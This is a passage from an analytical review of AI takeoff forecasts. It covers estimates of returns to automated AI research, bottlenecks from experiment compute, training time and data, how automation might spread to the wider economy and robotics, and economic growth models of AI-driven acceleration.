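Only the first row is a direct estimate. The upward adjustments almost triple r and the downward ones then reduce it by about 70%, so the result depends on two large corrections that nearly cancel. Without the upward adjustments, r would be about 0.4, and software progress would slow soon after the initial jump. The doubling for capability relies on small machine-learning experiments and on studies of productivity differences between people, neither of which measures AI researchers. Davidson's 2023 estimate of 1.25 is close to 1.2, but he also started from image recognition, so it adds little independent support.

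### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden then simulate what would happen after a company put fully automated researchers to work. They define these as AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that people would not pause the work to check its safety or understand it. The table shows the chance that software alone would produce a given amount of progress.

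| Amount of AI progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The estimate of 60% for three years therefore applies only after full automation, and is not a forecast of when that will happen. The three years are measured at recent rates of progress from software and chips combined. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of its own progress in one year.

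This 60% is also separate from the 60% chance that r is above 1. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so six years' worth is 24 doublings. Their median guess is that full automation would initially make software progress eight times as fast. At that speed, software would double 32 times in a year without accelerating further, so it could complete three years of progress in one even if r were slightly below 1.

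The initial speedup matters at least as much as r, and it is also a guess. Five AI researchers cited by Davidson and Houlden estimated that total AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, which corresponds to software progress about 10 times as fast on average. Other methods give 15, 21 and 28 times. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower median, partly because weaker AI will have found many of the easy improvements before full automation. They call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and don't trust its exact numbers.

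They are more confident in the broad result. They think AI progress over one year could easily be more than three times as fast as before, and possibly more than ten times, but not 30 times unless AI discovers a radically different approach.

### Scarce experiment compute

A shortage of compute for experiments could slow AI researchers down. The estimates of r are also in doubt, because past software progress happened while computing power was growing very quickly. Some of the gains attributed to people's work may have come from running more experiments.

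Davidson and Houlden allow for this by keeping experiment compute fixed and giving labour an exponent of 0.5. But their formula multiplies the two inputs, so enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. If labour and compute are stronger complements than this, research will approach a maximum speed as labour grows. Since improvements will also keep getting harder to find, software progress will eventually slow however many AI researchers the company runs.

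Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If someone could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. The maximum speed of research would then rise with the quality of the software. They acknowledge that this argument is weaker if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current models, since those models keep growing.

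They also argue that AI researchers would get more out of each experiment. They could remove bugs beforehand, choose what to test more carefully and stop a run as soon as its result was clear. They could use small experiments to predict large ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. They could also concentrate on methods that need few large experiments, such as prompting and fine-tuning.

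Small experiments may be a poor guide, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that algorithms for the main stage of training became 1.5 times as efficient each year for small training runs and 2.5 times as efficient for the largest. Much of the past progress may therefore have come from ideas that help only when developers have more computing power than before. If their computing power stopped growing, software progress could fall to less than half its old rate, even with the same research effort.

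Another possible explanation for the pattern is that developers looked for ideas that work at large scale because they expected more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if the stock of chips were fixed, AI researchers might look for ways to make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) provide the most direct evidence on how well research labour and experiment compute can replace each other. They estimated this from changes in the relative prices of the two, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Scarce experiment compute is therefore a serious reason to doubt the higher estimates of r, although Davidson and Houlden have already included part of its effect in their estimate of 1.2.

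### Time to train new models

Even if AI researchers had plenty of good ideas, they might have to wait months for a new model to train before they could use them. Eth and Davidson respond that better algorithms also shorten training runs, so developers could use some of their software gains to train the next model faster. In one version of their simulation, Davidson and Houlden subtract the gains used for faster training from progress elsewhere, and their broad conclusions do not change.

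In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that software cannot become infinitely good in a finite time if every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, however large each improvement is. The usual equations allow it whenever r is above 1 because they treat AI as improving continuously. In reality, developers improve AI in steps, and the minimum time limits how many they can complete before any given date.

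To reach infinity in a finite time, the steps would have to become ever shorter. If the first took two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many steps would fit into four years. Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could shorten training indefinitely. He expects progress to accelerate as AI removes human delays, then settle at a high but steady growth rate, and finally level off as AI approaches whatever limits its intelligence.

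This is a strong argument against infinite progress, which Ord doubts anyone in the field expects. It is a weaker argument against the speedups that Davidson and Houlden predict. They equate three years of recent progress with about 1,000 times as much effective compute. If each new model took three months to train, a company could complete four rounds in a year. To make three years of progress in that time, it would have to raise effective compute about 5.6-fold in each round. At recent rates, effective compute grows about 1.8-fold in three months. So a minimum training time would make very large speedups difficult, but a threefold speedup would remain possible if AI researchers could find enough improvements for each round.

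Ord warns that a steady speedup can be dangerous even if research doesn't keep accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast, the world would see a decade of progress every year.

### The loop before full automation

Eth and Davidson's condition applies after AI has taken over all AI research. Until then, people still do some of the work, and extra copies of AI may add little.

In Cunningham and Shetty's 2026 apple-picking model, each research advance is an apple, and AI can reach apples only up to a certain height. Tadepalli explains that the model assumes abundant AI labour, so AI soon picks all the apples it can reach. After that, more copies of the same AI would find almost nothing, and progress would depend on people and on building AI that can reach higher. The feedback loop in which AI labour improves AI would therefore stay weak until AI could do nearly everything.

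Cunningham and colleagues see signs of this in a 2026 METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars on a run. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task, so they are weak evidence about AI research in general, but they suggest that running more copies of current AI may not help much.

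If AI is better at some parts of research than others, it could also produce a short burst of progress. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that stage free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts "growth spurts" and expect AI to help most with work whose results developers can check cheaply.

None of this means that AI has to do every last task before the loop becomes strong. In Tadepalli's model, AI never quite takes over all research, but the share left to people keeps shrinking. Progress can still accelerate without end, provided that both of these exceed 1:

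efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / [(1 − σ)β]

As AI technology improves, η measures how quickly each chip does more work on tasks AI has already taken over, and μ measures how quickly the share of tasks left to people shrinks. σ is still the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and the other letters have the same meanings as before. Both conditions are necessary because with greater efficiency alone, the tasks people still do would limit research, and greater capability alone would spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

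Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, and efficiency returns of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Software progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of them, so a shortage of AI labour limits progress more often than a lack of capability does. This seems to contradict the apple-picking model, in which AI labour is plentiful, but the NanoGPT experiment tested one generation of agents on one task, while Tadepalli estimates what would limit progress over many generations.

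The 49% figure is probably too high if shortages of chips for experiments or training also limit research, because Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers. His estimate also depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. When he divides his simulations into five groups by that rate, progress keeps accelerating in none of the slowest group and in 85% of the fastest.

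### How strong the loop is in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is already improving itself strongly enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers:

1. how much software efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort
2. how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
3. how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency grows

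Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three numbers is above 1. The first is set at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The third is estimated at about 6.5, with capability measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

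The best available estimate of the actual gain in productivity is about 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

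Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but appears to be getting stronger. Their figure of 9% per point could be wrong in either direction. They think engineers overestimate their own gains, and if the real gain were twofold, each point would add only about 4%. But 9% is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the loop was too weak over the whole period than that it is too weak now.

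Ord argues more generally that such tests, made at one level of capability, cannot show whether progress will keep accelerating, because the strength of the loop may change as AI improves. A product above 1 would therefore be some evidence for a software-driven takeoff, but would not prove that one will happen.

The software loop and feedback loops that run through economic output can together be strong enough to accelerate AI progress, even if neither is strong enough alone. Cunningham and colleagues show this using the method of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), whose NBER working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* analyses several feedback loops at once. On the figures above, the software loop has a strength of about 0.6, so AI progress could accelerate if the economic loops added more than 0.4, though the takeoff would not depend on software alone.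 Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the strength of the economic loops, which they expect to work more slowly than the software loop.

### What an early lead in research changes

If AI research is automated first, the software loop starts sooner, but this does not make r greater than 1. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how much researchers need experiments. Neither depends on how many jobs AI could do in the rest of the economy.

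The order of automation has a small indirect effect on r. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by about 0.17 for each tenfold improvement in software. If an early lead let AI take over research when software was ten times less advanced, r would be about 0.17 higher at that moment. This could matter, because their median estimate of r is only 0.2 above the threshold of 1. But the company would also have fewer chips than if it had automated research later, so it could run fewer AI researchers and experiments. If AI automated the economy first and r were still above 1 when AI took over research, a software-driven acceleration could begin then, with a larger stock of chips.

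The further ahead research automation is, the more software progress it takes to automate everything else. In the worked example, if research is one order of magnitude ahead, AI that can do all research needs ten times as much effective compute to do everything else. That is about a year of progress at the rate Davidson and Houlden give, and by Eth and Davidson's rough comparison, software could provide it in about a year even with an r of 0.7. If research is three orders of magnitude ahead, AI needs a thousand times as much effective compute. With an r of 0.7, software progress would probably slow down long before then, and the rest of the takeoff would have to wait for more chips.

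## Would automated AI research soon automate the rest of the economy?

In the worked example where research is one order of magnitude ahead, AI learns the last fifth of economy-wide tasks about ten weeks after it can do all AI research. The example assumes that the effective compute that automated researchers gain improves AI at research and at other work at the same time. If better software mostly made AI better at research, the software loop could run for years while the work of accountants and teachers hardly changed.

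### Why progress might spread

AI's past record is the best evidence for a strong link between automating AI research and automating the rest of the economy. Between about 2019 and 2023, developers trained increasingly large models on internet text, and the models improved at many tasks they hadn't been specifically trained to do. Paleka (2025), in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, calls these gains "unintentional". Cunningham and colleagues note that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If better algorithms are equivalent to more compute, software progress should keep raising general ability at a similar rate. But the index's benchmarks mostly cover work that is easy to score, so the index may not represent the rest of the economy well.

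Automated researchers could also work directly on automating other occupations. Developers now teach AI many skills through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives a score. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites an account from Mechanize, a company that builds these practice tasks, in which one engineer spends a week fixing a single failure in a leading model. At that rate, 100,000 AI engineers working at human speed could fix 100,000 failures a week. Extending AI to a new job would then be cheap, as long as the AI engineers could recognise good work in that job.

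Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argue that AI able to replace a researcher could already do most other jobs, which also supports a strong link between automating AI research and automating the rest of the economy.

### The case that it would not spread

Reed expects automation to spread slowly to the rest of the economy. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He predicts that AI researchers working in an isolated data centre would raise their models' test scores without making the models much better at anything outside the laboratory.

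Reed argues that AI, like people, gets good at what it practises. It can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but is nowhere near able to practise law, and it can still lose at tic-tac-toe. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work step by step. Reed's example is the board game Dominion. There is plenty of strategy advice for it online, but training on that advice teaches a model to write well about the game, but not to win it. Coding is an exception, because the code people have posted online is the work itself.

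To show how much this matters, he asks how good AI would be at coding today if the internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching the current level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and thinks most other work is now in the position coding would have been in without the internet.

The usual reply is that better algorithms will let AI learn from less data. Reed answers that even an enormous improvement is useless with no data at all. That claim seems too strong for office work, which leaves behind emails, drafts and spreadsheets. But employers own most of those records, so AI developers would have to buy them or persuade customers to share them. Reed adds that developers could instead recreate parts of the economy, for example by building factories and paying workers to wear cameras. This would also take time and a lot of money.

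AI researchers might also simulate the missing practice, but Reed doubts that they could tell whether a simulation was teaching the right thing. He cites SWE-bench, which tests AI on problems from real software projects whose maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. He also argues that some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody can know which product customers will prefer before they can buy it.

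This last point is a better argument against AI that far surpasses people than against AI that matches them. Human managers don't know in advance what customers will buy either, and they find out by trying things. An AI could do a manager's job the same way, and takeoff models require only that it match the people now doing the work.

Another possible solution is AI that learns on the job, as a new employee does. Reed replies that researchers could not develop a good method for this without a varied set of real problems to test it on. I think this is his weakest argument, because researchers could test such a method on any task new to the model, including unfamiliar games, software and school subjects. The method might still transfer badly to jobs where mistakes take years to appear.

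### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues express a similar worry in their model of the software loop by dividing AI's abilities into two kinds. Narrow capabilities help to improve algorithms, and broad capabilities produce economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into software, so software progress can accelerate without them improving anything else. Broad capabilities follow

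growth rate of broad capabilities = p × growth rate of software efficiency

where p is the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when software efficiency rises by 1%. If p is constant, both accelerate together. But suppose that software's growth rate doubles with each tenfold improvement in efficiency. If p falls by half over the same improvement, broad capabilities will keep growing at the same rate as before, and if it falls further, they will slow down.

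Cunningham and colleagues think p could fall if scaling were enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms but a lack of data held it back elsewhere. They find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Yet their best guess, based on the same benchmark index, is that the relationship between compute and capability is roughly constant. In a note for METR (2026), two of them list abilities specific to research among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but say the evidence for these reasons is not overwhelming.

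They also call the division into two kinds a strong simplification. The real boundary may be between work that is easy to check and work that is not. A "narrow" acceleration would then include mathematics and most coding, and would affect the economy very unevenly.

How far progress spreads therefore depends on what AI has to learn before it can do all AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gives preliminary evidence from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research on their own, even though they do well on tasks with checkable answers. An AI that only optimised algorithms against a score would have little practice at work like management or law, but one that could also choose research questions and interpret ambiguous results would have learned to cope with slow, unclear feedback in at least one field. Reed's argument is therefore stronger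 while research is only partly automated than once AI can do all of it.

Uneven abilities could also slow the software loop. One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) used the term "model spikiness" for AI that excels at mathematics but is much weaker at creative writing. The study reports the view that more uniform abilities would make rapid acceleration more likely, because models could improve themselves without getting stuck where they are weak.

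### A year or two of neglect

Paleka also expects automation of other work to lag behind AI research, but because of developers' priorities. He argues that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research, and that for now it has little reason to automate anything else except to earn money or attract investors and staff.

AI companies are always working on AI research, so they use up easy gains in automating it as soon as those gains appear, and automation advances steadily. Other work gets less attention. Paleka expects "a year or two" in which publicly available models perform far below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research. Once developers finish automating research, they can turn to the neglected work and automate it quickly. A teacher or a fiction writer would experience automation more abruptly than an AI researcher.

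If he is right, effective compute alone does not determine how much of the economy's work AI can do. The economy-wide curve would stay low while developers neglected automating the wider economy, and then rise steeply. This would matter a great deal in a fast takeoff, such as the worked example with research one order of magnitude ahead, which lasts about two years. A year or two of neglect could double the takeoff's length.

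The fast catch-up is the less certain half of the forecast. Paleka notes that AI companies can record their own researchers at work and train models to imitate them, which is harder to do with teachers. He also expects the remaining skills to be more specialised and less related to each other than those that improved together before 2023. Both points suggest that automating other work might take a long time even after it became a priority, unless automated researchers could do most of the work of building practice tasks.

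The neglect may also be shorter than he expects. Erdil and Barnett point out that most of the benefit of research goes to people outside the company that pays for it, whereas a company can charge customers directly for AI that does ordinary office work. AI companies that keep their discoveries secret keep more of the benefit, but even they need revenue to buy chips.

### Two delays in one occupation

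Reed and Paleka both describe delays in capability. Davidson distinguishes these from delays in adoption. Law illustrates the difference, although the later steps are conjecture because AI has not yet reached them.

AI can already pass the bar exam, which has set questions and a marking scheme. A practising lawyer also has to find out what a client wants, negotiate with an opponent and draft contracts whose flaws may not appear until a dispute years later. Law firms keep most records of this work confidential. If Paleka is right, developers could close much of the gap within a year or two of making law a priority, perhaps by paying lawyers to write and mark practice cases. In Reed's view, AI would first have to work on real cases, though he allows that AI companies can use some of their own legal work for this. AI might therefore learn to review a software company's contracts long before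 it could handle a divorce.

Suppose that AI can do all of a lawyer's cognitive tasks more cheaply than a person. Cunningham and colleagues warn that regulation or slow adoption could keep people employed in work that AI could do. A court might accept only licensed lawyers, an insurer might refuse to cover advice that no person had checked, and a firm that bills by the hour might be slow to change. Legal work would then count as fully automated on the economy-wide curve while law firms employed as many people as before.

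In most takeoff models, slow adoption of this kind would reduce the income from AI but would not stop AI from improving at law. In Reed's account, it would also stop that improvement. If AI needs real cases to become a good lawyer, rules that keep it away from clients also keep it from learning. Cunningham and colleagues include a similar loop in their wider model, in which AI raises economic output, a larger economy generates more data, and the data make AI more capable.

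In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects quick adoption because AI that could do a whole job would be more like a newly arrived skilled worker than a new kind of machine. He calls a few years of delay a rounding error because nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for predicting the date of full automation, but if takeoff would otherwise take only two to five years, a few years of delay could double its length.

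### Robots and factories

Davidson's curves cover only cognitive tasks. Even if AI could do all of them, people would still have to lay bricks and repair pipes until there were enough robots.

Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, thinks that AI able to do every remote job could also control robots, since remote work includes real-time control and spatial reasoning. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over 50 years, but people had to program each movement in advance. Binder assumes that AI has already mastered cognitive work, so he does not answer Reed's argument. Robots may also need practice, and developers now train them partly on recordings of people operating machines by remote control.

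Binder then asks how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work with today's production methods. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses American government data on what each of 398 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it needs. The idea is easiest to see in an economy that makes a single good and reinvests everything:

growth rate = (1 − a − d) / b

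Here a is the share of output used up as materials, d is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and b is the value of the equipment needed to produce one dollar of output a year. If a is 0.5, d is 0.1 and b is 0.8, the economy grows at a rate of 50% a year and doubles in about 1.4 years. Today's economy grows much more slowly, largely because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and there aren't enough workers to run many more factories.

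The table gives Binder's results as doubling times in years. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Equipment used as it is today | Factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI labour are free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots cost $30,000 each, and AI needs computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| New equipment takes a month to start producing, and buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
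| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Consumption matters much more than the cost of robots, which makes little difference. A $30,000 robot that ran around the clock in place of workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks.

These speeds apply to an economy that already makes mostly machines, metals and buildings. Machinery is about 1% of American output today and would be about 17% in the fastest-growing economy. Binder therefore expects a slow start, with electricity generation doubling in about four years and then again in about two.

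Binder also says that if some physical tasks proved hard to automate and people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everyone else could move to that task. This is the same as Davidson's minimum gain, and it depends on people being willing and able to move. Binder thinks regulation would slow growth but not stop it, since any country that allowed the robots would soon become much richer than those that did not.

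*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder. The person who posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. That seems right, because the calculations show how fast an automated economy could expand if its owners reinvested heavily, but not whether AI will learn to do the work or whether governments will allow the expansion.

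Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, start from existing factories instead. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. The world also makes only enough precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year.

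They then imagine that demand soars at the end of 2027 because robots can do most manual work. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These estimates leave out the later speed-up from robots helping to build more robots.

Even if AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies by the end of 2027, humanoid robots would probably be doing only a small share of physical work three years later. Billions of people do physical work. A robot that never stopped would work about as many hours as four full-time employees, so 10 million robots could replace roughly 40 million people.

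## Could broad economic growth drive takeoff instead?

The industrial growth that Binder describes would begin after AI could do all cognitive work. In an economy-driven takeoff, growth would come earlier and help AI reach that point through the money loop.

### From ordinary jobs to larger training runs

The loop has four steps:

1. Firms start to use AI for many kinds of work, such as bookkeeping, customer service and contract review.
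2. They produce more, and pay part of the gain to the companies that supply the AI.
3. Those companies, and investors who expect their revenue to grow, buy more chips.
4. Developers use some of the chips for larger training runs, and the resulting AI can do more kinds of work.

The other chips run more copies of existing AI. These raise output too, but they don't widen the range of tasks AI can do.

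Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show how powerful the extra copies could be. People can normally reinvest output in machines but not in workers, so a shortage of workers holds growth back. Once AI can replace workers, companies can buy labour as well. Output is then

Y = A × K^β

where K is everything that investment can buy, including AI workers, A is the level of technology, and β is how strongly output responds to K. If a second identical factory produces as much as the first, β is 1. In the American economy, each doubling of research effort has eventually produced about 0.32 doublings of technology. In the model, growth keeps accelerating if β + 0.32 is above 1, so it would do so even if β were only 0.7.

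They also consider an economy with no new technology. If people reinvest a share s of output, the economy can grow by more than 30% a year as long as an AI that does one person's work costs less than s^(10/7) × $150,000 to build. They put this cost at about $15,000, based on the price of chips and an estimate of how much computation the brain performs. People would then have to reinvest about 20% of output, which is normal for a Western country. If the cost were $50,000, people would have to reinvest 46%.

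Both calculations assume AI that can replace people in most or all jobs, so they apply to the end of takeoff and afterward. Earlier, people still do many tasks and output grows much less. The money loop can drive takeoff only if a partly automated economy produces enough extra income to pay for much larger training runs.

### Where past growth came from

In an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett begin their case for broad deployment with the sources of past growth. US output per hour worked grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and around half of that came from giving workers more and better equipment. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and equipment don't account for, grew by about 0.8% a year.

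The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only about 0.2 percentage points of annual growth in output per hour to research that private firms paid for. Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research, which is smaller than private research but benefits other firms more, contributes about as much. All research together then accounts for 0.4 points, or about a fifth of the growth. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

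The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in equipment and buildings and about $1 trillion in private research. The growth figures would imply this same five-to-one ratio if both kinds of investment had equally steep diminishing returns.

A 1% increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6%, which Erdil and Barnett think is around five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. Even if research were responsible for all growth in total factor productivity, a 1% increase in research would raise output by only about 0.3%.

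They conclude that most of AI's value will come from broad deployment, both before and after AI surpasses people at research. They also expect AI progress to come mainly from building more computing infrastructure, and they expect several disruptive waves of automation before AI transforms science. They accept that AI that automated all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

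### Why AI research may be different

Critics reply that the accounting shows what research contributed when the researchers were all people, who were few and expensive to train. AI could supply far more researchers than the economy has ever had.

Erdil and Barnett's own figures give this reply some support. AI workers equal to 1% of the workforce would raise output by about 0.6% in ordinary jobs. In research, they would increase the workforce by a fifth, because research accounts for about a twentieth of spending on labour. If research has one-fifth of labour's effect on output, that would eventually raise output by about 2%. This overstates the gain, because research also needs equipment. Still, it suggests that the first AI workers could be more valuable in research than elsewhere, although the benefit would take years to arrive.

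Because of that delay, the *Takeoff speeds report* treats general research as less important at first than goods production, where doubling the inputs doubles output at once. On the accounting above, doubling all American research would raise its contribution to growth from 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points a year, which would make output only about 4% higher after a decade.

This argument doesn't carry over to research on AI itself. Software efficiency is improving several-fold a year, so doubling its pace would make a large difference within months. The returns to research are probably higher too. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate for AI software is 1.2 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research, compared with 0.32 doublings of technology for the economy as a whole.

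Erdil and Barnett respond that AI research needs compute for experiments, which has grown as fast as software efficiency, by three to four times a year. They calculate that if AI research depends on chips as much as American factories depend on equipment, acceleration from software alone would die out after less than one order of magnitude. The comparison with factories is speculative, and they say nobody has a good estimate for AI research.

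The uses of AI that create most of its value can also differ from the uses that speed up AI progress. Suppose companies sell $1 trillion of AI bookkeeping and customer service, while AI labour worth $10 billion doubles the pace of software research in a few laboratories. Nearly all the value would come from deployment, but much of the acceleration would come from the laboratories. Growth accounting is good evidence about value, but the claim that AI progress will depend mostly on computing infrastructure is based on the separate argument about experiments.

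### Weak links

Many economists doubt that AI will raise output quickly, even with broad deployment. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises an article by Stanford economist Charles Jones. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user's productivity has not risen in proportion. Jones attributes this to "weak links", his term for what takeoff models call bottlenecks.

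Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build this into a model of growth. They start with an extreme case in which machines do some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changes. Output rises by a factor of

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of spending that went to those tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely good software would make the economy only about 2% larger if σ is 0.5.

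Cognitive labour accounts for perhaps a third of output. If AI did all of it infinitely well, output would rise by 18% with σ at 0.3, by 50% with σ at 0.5 and more than threefold with σ at 0.75. The low figures are partly due to assuming that displaced workers add nothing elsewhere. If they all moved into the remaining jobs, the gain with σ at 0.3 would be nearly 50%. Davidson's estimates are higher, mostly because of disagreement about σ. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited cognitive labour raises output about fourfold even if nobody builds more equipment, and another of his estimates is sixfold.

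To calibrate their model, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how many of those tasks were automated at different dates. For American private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. On the tasks they did, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would not have happened. Growth came mostly from spreading machines to new tasks, which fits the economy-first view.

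The paper calls the measurement "heroic". If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' advantage could be as small as 0.1 points a year.

### Slow growth or an explosion

Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth with a model in which output funds research, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and output rises again. In the January 2026 version, output is only 4% higher by 2040 than under constant growth, and 19% higher by 2060. They called these numbers very preliminary. In the March version, which assumes stronger bottlenecks and more slowly improving machines, the gain in 2060 is 13%. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.

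These results assume that AI continues the pattern of past automation. The March version adds a case in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. In that case, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output becomes infinite in the model shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

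The two cases differ so much because of a single number, which measures how strongly the loop feeds itself:

Φ = q × [h + m × k/(1 − k)]

Here q is the returns to research, about one-third. The terms h and m measure how much new ideas improve people and machines, and k is the share of income that goes to owners of machines, about 36%. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Φ is about 0.95 if machines keep improving as they have in private business, and about 2.1 if they all improve like computers. Modestly faster improvement in machines would raise Φ above 1 in the first case, though growth would still accelerate slowly at first.

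Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects large gains only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. Slides from his May 2026 talk of the same name show gains close to those in the March version if past patterns continue, and growth rising to 13% a year if machines everywhere improve as fast as computers.

Critics accept the model's weak-links logic more readily than its forecast. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that the model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can improve itself only by making the whole economy richer. *GATE* is similar in this respect, and the slow growth the weak-links model predicts is not evidence against a software-driven takeoff. Coey also thinks firms would aim research at the bottlenecks instead of improving all tasks alike, and that the model should include digital workers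 whose numbers grow with investment.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) goes further, arguing that σ no longer matters much once people are not the weak links, and that general-purpose AI and robots will replace people in most economically important work by about 2030. Bayesian Investor therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. This forecast depends on robots arriving much faster than even Denain and Rivière's most optimistic figure. Weak links could still stop limiting growth sooner than past data suggest, because most of Jones and Tonetti's data end before companies began to use today's AI.

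### How far money alone could go

Weak links matter for takeoff because the loop depends on extra income. For a rough estimate of how far the loop could go if neither chips nor software improved, suppose that world output starts at $100 trillion a year and a tenth of all the extra output goes to chips. Suppose also that AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and that each tenfold increase in chip spending adds 20 percentage points to that share.

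The table shows the share of tasks at which the loop stops, which depends on how much the world was already investing in computing. *GATE* implies that this investment was about 0.2% of world output around 2025. The last column gives the share if investors have already raised it to 1%.

| How output responds to automation | Chips start at 0.2% of output | Chips start at 1% of output |
|---|---|---|
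| Davidson's minimum gain | 56% | 34% |
| Maximum gain with σ at 0.3 | 65% | 41% |
| Davidson's maximum gain, with output limited to six times its starting level by a lack of equipment | 68% | 54% |

The loop stalls in every case, because each further 20 points costs ten times as much and income doesn't rise tenfold. The economy could keep growing if people built more equipment, but that would be slow. Once chips take a constant share of output, spending on them grows only as fast as the economy. At 30% a year, that spending would take almost nine years to grow tenfold.

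Broad deployment can therefore supply a large push early on, while chips' share of output is rising. Finishing the crossing within a few years also requires research to improve chips and software, so a takeoff driven only by money is unlikely to be fast. AI doesn't have to automate that research first, because human researchers already improve both, and the extra income could pay for more of them.

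Income from deployment may also grow more slowly than AI's usefulness. When machines do a task very cheaply, customers spend less on it and more on what remains scarce. Computing power has become enormously more abundant since the 1980s, yet Jones's slides show that information technology still earns only a few percent of American value added. Davidson also expects the share of income going to tasks to fall after AI automates them.

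### Customers or investors

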